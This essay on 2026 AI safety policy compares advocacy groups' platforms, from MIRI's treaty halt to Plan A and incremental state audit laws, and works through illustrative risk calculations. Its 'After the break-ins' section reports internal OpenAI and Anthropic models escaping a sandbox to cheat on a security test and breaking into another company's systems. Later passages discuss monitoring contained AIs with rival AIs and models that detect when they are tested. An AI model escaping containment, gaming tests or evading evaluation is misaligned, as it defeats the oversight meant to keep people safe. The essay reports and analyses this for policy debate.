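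The signatories were a small minority of the labs' employees but included senior figures such as Amodei, Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Clark and Pachocki also helped write the paper on intelligence explosions that GovAI's Alan Chan led. A count from the day of publication, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (about 2%).

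The letter calls for preparation and takes no position on slowing down now. People who see only a small chance of needing to slow down can support it as insurance, while people who want to stop today can support it because they need the same tools. Among the signatories, one OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Another signatory, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

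The request is close to MIRI's call for an off switch, which governments would build before deciding whether to use it. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress and was thankful for the effort behind it, but he criticized its "softpedaling". He would have asked for an option to "stop" before automated research got out of control. He also objected to the letter's hopeful opening, because experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He thinks security measures and oversight, two of the letter's reasons for seeking more time, would be useless against a superintelligence that was improving itself.

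thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording, since the word "stop" would have cost many signatures. He is probably right, given how far apart the signatories were. The price is that governments could build everything the letter requests and still have no agreement on when to use it. MIRI thinks waiting is probably fatal. Many of the signatories would presumably wait for clearer signs of danger.

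Company leaders made a similar argument in their own names. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among them that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, so an agreement can hold only if there are penalties for breaking it. But if each company would prefer to slow down whenever the others did, reliable monitoring might be enough. The tools requested in the letter are most useful in the second case, while the sanctions and military strikes in MIRI's draft treaty are suited to the first.

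By September, Amodei was publicly calling for slower progress, and the Center for AI Safety was arguing in its newsletter that Chinese companies would probably follow an American slowdown. PauseAI's marchers had asked company leaders in February to endorse a pause, so they had reason to see Amodei's call as a move toward their position. But a promise to slow down only if every competitor does commits a company to very little until someone organizes the agreement.

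### After the break-ins

The letter appeared twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and confined them to an isolated environment for a security test. The models broke out to try to cheat on the test, and OpenAI did not notice for several days. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Anthropic then searched its own records and found break-ins by its models going back to April.

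All the groups could cite these events to support what they already wanted. ARI called the attack a "warning shot" and, with the Alliance for Secure AI, asked Trump to open an investigation with help from independent auditors. The lead sponsors of state frontier laws used the same phrase in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), and connected the break-ins to the need to protect the public. People who expect gradual progress can see the attack as an early failure that lets governments correct their rules in time, while those who expect a fast takeoff may see it as one of the last failures that people will be able to contain.

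In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety draws a stronger conclusion than its lobbying arm's list of priorities suggests. It argues that computer security will take years to become good enough to contain advanced models, which are improving much faster, and it expects many more escapes "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down". The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how much a slowdown would help. A company could also reduce the danger without slowing the whole industry by giving its test models less freedom or keeping the guardrails on.

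The incidents also changed what Congress was willing to consider. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to throttle or shut down their systems on government orders. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would provide the power to stop a dangerous project, which the state laws lack. That may be enough for people who expect clear warnings. MIRI would object to the word "imminent", since it doubts that anyone can recognize the point of no return before passing it.

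There is less evidence that the break-ins changed any group's main demand. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published about two weeks before the attack, already urged readers to ask their representatives for an international halt, and Soares's later criticism of the letter is consistent with that. ControlAI's British bill in September continued a campaign for prohibition that began in 2024. ARI's call for an investigation was new, but even before the attack ARI had wanted testing to be required.

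Encode's platform had called for a global AI authority in 2024, so its part in the July letter may be a smaller change than it looks for a group known for state disclosure laws. The letter had more than a thousand signatures, so it was probably in preparation before Hugging Face's announcement. The best evidence of a change in position comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletters began to discuss slowing AI and regulating its development. These are arguments in a newsletter, though, and the Action Fund's list of priorities still doesn't ask for either measure.

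### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026, the president signed the order that gives the government early access to some powerful models. In *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the order and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory. IAPS wanted it to cover more dangers, as well as models that companies keep for internal use. In September, ARI joined more than two dozen groups from the left and right in asking Trump to publish the confidential framework behind the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) presents publication as a matter of both public benefit and American innovation, so groups could sign it without holding any particular view of superintelligence.

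On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the results. Nobody can enforce these commitments in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, so each company can choose its own.

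Judging by the groups' earlier publications, the accord gives most to those who think the main danger is a careless company. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended an internal audit team that reports to the board, and GovAI researchers have long favored outside audits. Encode's Illinois law will make audits compulsory from 2028, so the accord could bring some of them forward. But the accord's audits are voluntary, which falls short of the standard Americans for Responsible Innovation set before the June order, when Carson listed testing before release, mandatory standards and audits as basic measures and said that "voluntary commitments will not cut it".

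For anyone who wants a halt, the accord could be worse than nothing if it persuades politicians that the problem is under control. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as pressing ahead while companies police themselves. But the companies also agreed to develop shared standards that could later become law, so an incrementalist could treat the accord as a first step toward regulation. Which view is right depends partly on whether there will be time to improve on the accord.

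The accord's name complicates campaigns to ban superintelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If that definition covers ordinary AI, an American bill to prohibit "superintelligence" could appear to ban chatbots and medical software. The bill would have to define the term by what a system can do, as MIRI has tried to do in its draft treaty and ControlAI in its British bill.

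## How far beliefs explain the differences between platforms

Of the eight groups, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI ask for the most drastic measures and have also said the most about what they expect from AI. Some entries for the Center for AI Safety and GovAI come from their researchers' papers.

| Organization | Timelines | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Main route to catastrophe | Central ask |
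|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Perhaps within two years, probably within twenty (stated) | Fast (stated) | Very hard, perhaps the work of generations (stated) | Loss of control (stated) | A treaty to halt AI development |
| ControlAI | 2027 to 2039 (stated) | Possibly fast (implied) | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence (stated) | Loss of control (stated) | A twenty-year prohibition on superintelligence |
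| PauseAI | Uncertain, with a small chance of months (stated) | Possibly weeks or less (stated) | Perhaps unsolvable (stated) | Loss of control (stated) | A global pause |
| Center for AI Safety | Unknown | Fast once AI does all AI research (stated) | A rushed project would probably lose control (stated) | Racing, among four sources of risk (stated) | No single ask; chip security and deterrence |
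| Encode | Unknown | Slow enough for laws to catch up (implied) | Unknown | Misuse and loss of control (stated) | State transparency and audit laws |
| GovAI | The coming decades (stated) | Slow enough for regulators to learn (implied) | Unknown | Misuse and accidents (implied) | No single ask; research on standards and audits |
| IAPS | Major change in the coming years (stated) | Unknown | Tractable, or a halt is unattainable (implied) | Misuse and racing (implied) | Chip controls, security and government capacity |
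| ARI | Growing danger in the coming years (stated) | Unknown | Unknown | Misuse and misalignment (stated) | Federal safeguards that leave room for innovation |

A belief inferred from a group's platform can't be evidence that beliefs produce platforms. That evidence has to come from stated beliefs, and only four of the eight groups have stated a view on alignment.

### Pessimism about alignment

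Three of those four want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and for MIRI that demand follows directly from its view of alignment.

Some individuals fit the same pattern. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which the philosopher William MacAskill gives 1 to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover and favours many partial measures. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the risk would be close to 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says the world should probably slow down now. MIRI's research leaders put the risk of extinction above 90% and want a halt.

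The Center for AI Safety is the exception among the four groups. Hendrycks thinks a country that automated AI research at full speed would very probably lose control of it. His view is at least as pessimistic as ControlAI's statement that nobody knows how to control such systems, but the Center doesn't ask for a prohibition.

### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group outside the eight, is a harder case for the theory. In July 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 50%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. By November the group expected this even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably become good enough in 2027 that a company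 would choose it over the best human research team.

Their update relied on an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind the estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

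Early timelines do not always lead a group to demand a halt. AI Futures Project has early timelines, but its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence by about ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the proposal Plan A and gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

Plan A is a deal between the United States and China to prevent a fast takeoff while AI development continues openly in several companies and countries. Inspectors would first trace chips, much as they would under MIRI's draft treaty. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan. These chips would move to data centres that both countries could audit.

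Development would stop for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up their monitoring equipment. It would then resume under a limit on AI capabilities that the two countries would raise together. Developers would have to publish their research methods, and Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that only the model weights would stay secret. This openness would help outsiders find dangerous practices and would let slower companies catch up so that no single company or government controlled the strongest AI.

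In the mid-2030s, development would stop again once AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Because the plan doesn't assume that these systems would be trustworthy, guards and slow network connections would keep them inside secure data centres, and AI from rival companies would monitor them for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would first try to make them honest enough to be useful, then have huge numbers of them work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the stop could continue past 2040.

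Life would still change very quickly during this slowdown. The authors expect the economy to double roughly every year in the mid-2030s and only 8% of Americans to have paid work by 2036 or 2037. Governments would share the new wealth through a payment to every citizen.

The new chips would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a race that restarted in 2040 would begin with 10,000 times as much. To discourage a new race, each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. The United States might build some in Mongolia, and China some in Canada, so that troops could disable them without attacking either power's territory.

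The threat might not work, because destroying the data centres would wreck both economies. Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that governments might not dare to do it if they thought the danger was probably small. He said he would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres instead. This part of the plan closely resembles the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. A commenter on *AI 2040* who said he had co-written that proposal complained that the new plan hadn't credited it.

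### What separates Plan A from MIRI's halt

Kokotajlo shares much of MIRI's outlook. He expects AI to improve very quickly once it automates research and thinks that under current conditions it would more likely than not turn against people. He also doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment in ten years.

But he thinks AI could help them do it. He imagines a billion human-level AI researchers working at 100 times human speed, which would do 100 billion years of research every year, and finds it plausible that they could solve alignment within a few years if they were honest. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's Nate Soares expects people who rely on AI for this work to settle on wrong answers. If Soares is right, more researchers of the same kind would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

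They also disagree about how long governments would keep a deal. Kokotajlo's main objection to a full shutdown is that it would eventually collapse and then companies would race again. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear agreement, which barely lasted two years, and the American-Russian limits on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades but expired in 2026. A country might also hide the missing 1.5% of chips and use them to build dangerous AI, although the authors think that would take more than a decade.

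These two disagreements are connected, because a harder alignment problem requires a longer-lasting treaty. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Someone who expects AI to solve alignment within a decade can accept a fairly fragile treaty, whereas MIRI may need one that lasts for generations.

The two plans' main disagreement about AI is therefore whether human-level AI can safely do most of the alignment research. But Kokotajlo says he might support a shutdown if he became convinced that stable agreements could last for decades, and he could become convinced of that without changing his beliefs about AI.

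The two camps also disagree less than their demands suggest. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project proposal, one of its authors wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down.

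### Law, money and politics

Groups with similar beliefs can also have different platforms because they operate under different constraints. Lobbying law, one such constraint, explains very little of the difference, since a group's legal form is a poor guide to how much it asks for. At the Center for AI Safety, the charity discusses slowing AI down, but the lobbying arm doesn't ask for it.

Funding is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic's donations to a political group that ARI's president helped found may make him more cautious, but Encode and IAPS say they take no corporate money, and their platforms are modest too. Philanthropic donors might also prefer groups whose demands look achievable, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the donors' influence from a group's own caution.

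The intended audience explains more of the differences between platforms than beliefs do. IAPS needs the attention of Trump administration officials and Encode needs a broad coalition, so their demands are weak evidence of what they privately fear.

Apart from beliefs, the best-supported explanation for the differences between platforms is each organization's judgement about what can pass. Encode moved to the weaker SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed, and nothing it published suggests that it had become more optimistic about AI in the meantime.

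MIRI faced the same choice and decided differently. Members of both houses of Congress have asked it for concrete legislation, according to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. MIRI distinguishes less useful bills that are easier to pass and could serve as stepping stones from harder ones that would address the central problem. It says it has far more to offer on the harder ones, and it wrote its draft treaty for a world whose leaders already understand the danger. Kokotajlo defended his own plan similarly, telling Axios that it is still good to recommend what would work even if the audience probably won't listen.

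He does take some account of politics, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China, partly because this is more plausible. Domestic regulation could also start sooner. Plan A's deal begins in 2029, after the date by which he thought AI research had an even chance of being fully automated. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, so the same forecasters now have separate domestic and international demands.

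Some groups may also ask for different things because they have divided the work. PauseAI, which treats its pause as a means to an end, describes such a division, but its account doesn't show that MIRI and ControlAI agreed to it. Dividing the work may explain why PauseAI organizes marches while MIRI drafts treaties, but it doesn't explain why Encode seeks disclosure instead of a ban.

### Field's survey of AI experts

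A survey can test the link between beliefs and policy views on many more cases. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

Field asked them to rate nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He also asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from never to as fast as possible.

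The responses formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents in the second cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they put more weight on safety.

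Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people who shared that concern must therefore have disagreed about how fast to proceed, much as the eight groups do.

These results suggest that beliefs about control and views on the pace of AI are correlated, but they don't show that one causes the other. Someone who wants AGI soon may look for reasons to think people can control it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. This is more consistent with settled worldviews than with opinions that change with each new argument.

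The survey also addresses only part of the question, since it covered when to build AGI but not whether governments should require audits or sign a treaty. Only about ten respondents worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and the results predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Which belief matters most

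Beliefs about how hard alignment is separate the eight platforms better than any other belief in the table. All three groups that want a prohibition say they don't know how anyone could control superintelligence, and no group that expects alignment to be easy asks for an open-ended halt. Expected timelines separate the platforms much less well, since the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence earlier than most of the eight and still wants companies to keep developing AI. Takeoff speed doesn't separate them well either, because Hendrycks and MIRI both fear a fast takeoff but want different policies.

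Pessimism about alignment doesn't always lead people to demand a halt, as Hendrycks and Kokotajlo show. Both think governments would break or evade the wrong kind of agreement. Pessimists' choice of platform therefore depends heavily on what they expect from governments. Among the five groups that don't seek a prohibition, audience and political judgement probably explain more of the differences than any belief about AI.

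Eight cases cannot establish much more than this. If pessimism were unrelated to demands, the three groups that want a prohibition would have a one in 56 chance of being the three most pessimistic of the eight. But only four groups have stated their views, and among those four the same pattern would have a one in four chance of occurring. Hendrycks may also be more pessimistic than ControlAI, which would break the pattern.

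The eight groups are also not independent cases. They borrow ideas from one another, and Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that fear extinction from AI as a small world. All eight take severe risks from AI seriously, so that belief can't explain their differences, but it may explain why sceptics reject all their platforms. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, found Plan A so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, because he doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful.

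Changes over time so far give mixed evidence that beliefs shape platforms. Christiano once thought gradual improvement more likely than runaway progress. He now expects much faster gains within a year or two and urges an immediate slowdown, which suggests that his forecast affected his advice. Encode, by contrast, changed its demand after a veto. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward in November 2026, but eight days later it published a proposal to pace AI by reallocating computing power, the same general approach it had taken in July.

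## What each platform achieves if its expectations are wrong

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone knows which expectations are right, so a platform designed for one future may have to work in another. Most of the differences between platforms appear in three futures. In the first, superintelligence arrives within about two years and nobody has solved alignment. In the second, AI improves gradually over a decade or more while alignment research keeps up. In the third, developers can control their systems and the main danger is misuse.

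The platforms fall roughly into three types. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI want some form of halt. The Center for AI Safety, IAPS and ARI have mixed platforms that combine chip controls, better security and limits on misuse. Encode's platform is incremental. GovAI doesn't fit any one type because its researchers have proposed several kinds of measures.

### Three possible worlds

| World | Halt | Mixed platform | Incremental law |
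|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within two years, alignment unsolved | Removes most of the danger if it starts in time; could cause conflict over enforcement | Makes theft harder and might delay some projects; threats of sabotage could start a war | Gives earlier warning but little power to act on it; costs little |
| Gradual progress, alignment improving | Reduces a smaller risk further; delays medical and economic benefits | Protects models and preserves the American lead; worsens relations with China | Lets rules improve after each failure; adds compliance costs |
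| Misuse is the main danger | Keeps stronger models from attackers but leaves existing ones in use | Restricts access directly; reduces privacy and open research | Exposes weak safeguards; does little about models anyone can download |

In the first world, every platform would probably be too late, since PauseAI's leaders expect to need two or three years just to build their movement. The most useful measures would be ones officials can use within days, such as the June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend its most capable models. MIRI's off switch would give governments more such powers in advance.

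A halt does the most harm relative to its benefit in the second world. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year halt would remove 80% of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save 640 million lives on average. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 620 million deaths over ten years. If superintelligence could prevent all of them, the halt would lead to almost as many deaths as it prevented. If superintelligence could prevent only one in ten, the halt would prevent about ten times as many deaths as it led to.

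In the third scenario, halting training is badly targeted and might even do harm. Bostrom points out that a pause could prolong the danger from existing AI if more advanced systems would have helped people defend themselves.

### An illustrative calculation

A platform reduces risk only if governments adopt it and it works. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

risk reduced = chance of adoption × effectiveness × risk

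The following example uses invented numbers. Effectiveness means the share of the risk that a policy removes once governments adopt it.

| World | Platform | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Risk reduced (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, 90% risk | Halt | 2% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Alignment is hard, 90% risk | Incremental law | 40% | 2% | 0.7 |
| Alignment is easier, 10% risk | Halt | 2% | 80% | 0.2 |
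| Alignment is easier, 10% risk | Incremental law | 40% | 30% | 1.2 |

The halt does better in the first case and incremental law in the second. The order reverses because the effectiveness of incremental law rises from 2% to 30%, not because the risk changes, since both platforms face the same risk within each case. Disclosure reduces the danger only if developers know how to fix what it reveals. Someone who put the risk at 90% but thought companies could fix their models under pressure should still prefer incremental law, which would then remove 10.8 points of risk.

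The ranking also depends on each policy's chance of adoption. If incremental law's chance stays at 40%, the halt needs a chance above 1% to do better if alignment is hard, and above 15% if alignment is easier. Between 1% and 15%, the better choice depends on how hard one expects alignment to be.

The chances of adoption are very hard to estimate. The AI Futures Project gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance, a range that includes the upper turning point. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The 40% estimate for incremental law might also be too low, because three states have already passed versions of it. If its adoption were certain, it would remove 1.8 points even when alignment is hard, compared with 1.4 for the halt.

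Someone who doesn't know whether alignment is hard can average the results for the two cases, weighting each by its probability. With the numbers in the table, the halt is the better choice only if they put the chance that alignment is hard above about 59%.

The formula leaves out the ways each campaign could help or hurt the other. An incremental law might produce evidence that persuades governments to adopt a halt, or it might persuade them that they have done enough. The formula also leaves out any harm from failure. If a halt has a 2% chance of adoption and a failed campaign for it raises the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, the expected benefit disappears even when alignment is hard.

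### The case that a pause could backfire

Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. But he argues that people alive today may be better off if superintelligence arrives fairly soon. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence cures ageing. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone, they would then have an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years left, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much superintelligence could extend life.

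In a second model, waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the delay that maximizes average lifespan. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and almost 14 years for a starting risk of 80%.

With MIRI's figure of 90%, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 15 years, not far from ControlAI's twenty. But the launch would then go ahead with about a 19% chance of killing everyone, because by that point another year of ordinary deaths would outweigh what another year of research would save.

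If safety research makes no progress, the results are sensitive to how much people value future years. With a starting risk of 80%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if people value all future years equally, but never to launch if they value each later year 3% less than the one before.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and reduces people's interests mostly to their own well-being. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for very long lives. He would want consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Another uncomfortable implication of the simplest model is that a plan certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable if the survivors each gained 1,400 years.

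Bostrom says that his paper supports no particular policy and leaves the question of future generations for later work. Haggstrom considers this caveat inadequate because policymakers may act on the paper anyway. Kokotajlo answers the complaint about delayed benefits more directly, telling Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

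Defection is a more practical problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six months, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Shorter secret projects take more monitoring to deter. In the paper's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

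These figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. But they show a weakness in any long pause that lets countries keep adding chips. Plan A's second stop is due to last about five years, far longer than the pause in Gan's main example. A treaty that limited the total number of chips as well as training would leave cheats with fewer chips to use.

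Countries may also have less reason to cheat on a moratorium than critics suppose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a moratorium goes against a state's self-interest. A government that expects to lose control of superintelligence gains nothing by building it first. A government that expects to keep control may still be tempted to build it, so a moratorium is easier to sustain when governments share MIRI's view of alignment.

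Bostrom also warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests this concern under the extreme assumption that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff still cuts the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the developer resumes with more computing power and so spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the risk, because the developer spends the pause running a model that is already dangerous.

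An early pause loses its benefit if rapid advances are much more dangerous than slow ones, as Bostrom fears. He prefers a late pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly to AGI and then wait for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive in that period, because researchers could study the real system.

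Scher and colleagues reject a late pause because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. They think even a five-year pause might be too short, although it could reduce the risk substantially. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said racing to stay ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Bostrom's plan is better only if researchers can safely study a system that might already be able to deceive them.

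The last objection is Bostrom's fear that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarian rule, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks a permanent ban is more likely if a broad political movement has made superintelligence taboo than if officials adopt a pause for practical reasons. This is a particular problem for PauseAI, which is trying to build such a movement. ControlAI's twenty-year term offers some protection, but governments could renew it. Supporters of a halt reply that a race also concentrates power in the hands of the winner.

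### The case that incremental law comes too late

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. Lifland and colleagues expect that by then a company will probably prefer AI to the best human research team. Kokotajlo gave even odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments took no decisive action. If these forecasts are right, the first audits may begin after AI has taken over much of the work they are meant to oversee.

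The timing of risk within a takeoff makes this worse. In Gan's scenario, which borrows its 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, about half of the progress and three quarters of the risk come in the last three months. An annual audit would have only a one in four chance of falling in those months. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks would probably reach officials only once in that time.

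One reply is that the typical machine learning researcher expects much slower progress, which would give legislators time to revise their laws repeatedly.

Supporters of incremental law can also answer that a halt would come even later, since no government has adopted one. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would arrive in time, but it doesn't show that a disclosure law would work in the first scenario.

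Revanur replies that states with experienced regulators could step in quickly. In a fast takeoff, this works only if those states have already created the power to stop development.

### Policies with a trigger

A conditional policy stays mild until a warning sign appears, then becomes strict. GovAI's coordinated pausing applies this idea to individual models. In a late 2024 TIME article, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a version for countries, called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Members, including the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Models that existed in 2024 would remain legal, as would specialized systems for tasks such as climate modelling.

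*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the terms in more detail. Government safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold at regular intervals during development, with access to their internal workings. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make the developer pause.

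In principle, the treaty could work in all three worlds. If alignment improved steadily, developers would keep passing the tests and lose little time. If alignment failed, the institutes would call a halt. Misuse also counts as an unacceptable risk, so a model that could help terrorists might trigger a pause even if its developer controlled it perfectly.

All this depends on who decides that the trigger has been reached. The Existential Risk Observatory chose safety institutes because they are expert at testing and independent of the AI companies. They are not independent of governments, though, and a government may not want to stop its own leading company. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, each knowing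 that a pause could help the other side. MIRI's draft avoids this by giving both countries a veto over large training runs.

The institutes would also need a standard for acceptable risk. The proposal in TIME would let developers continue if they can show that the risk of losing control is below, for example, 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. That is about 11% per company per year, more than 5,000 times the nuclear limit.

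Both limits would be hard to verify. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below 0.002% a year, developers would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, added up across many copies of a model. They would have to rely instead on a theory of why their models are safe, and nobody has one for advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If applied strictly today, the treaty would therefore ban new general models above the threshold.

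The 2025 version says that institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does. It leaves unclear what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe, which could be true of many advanced models. The treaty would resemble incremental law if it let those models proceed, and MIRI's halt if it stopped them.

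A trigger is easier to design for the risk of misuse than for the risk of takeover by a superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion to run a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. A clear result could persuade politicians who distrust ordinary tests. Researchers cannot run a comparable trial of whether a superintelligence would take over, because a takeover might be irreversible.

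Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system whose risk stayed at 90% would have a one in a thousand chance of passing three tests in a row, while a system with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems, but they are poor at showing that a system is safe enough. They would be even weaker against a model that could detect that it was being tested.

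The trigger might also come too late. The Existential Risk Observatory itself warned that one breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months of training. Inspectors and chip records would need to be in place before then, so the treaty would require almost as much preparation as a halt.

Even with an accurate trigger, a government could have to break one of its own limits. Gan examined a policy that caps the risk at about 5% a month and, to keep a rival from catching up, limits the total delay to 12 months. No policy could meet both limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. The government would then have to accept more risk or give up its lead, unless its rival had agreed to stop too.
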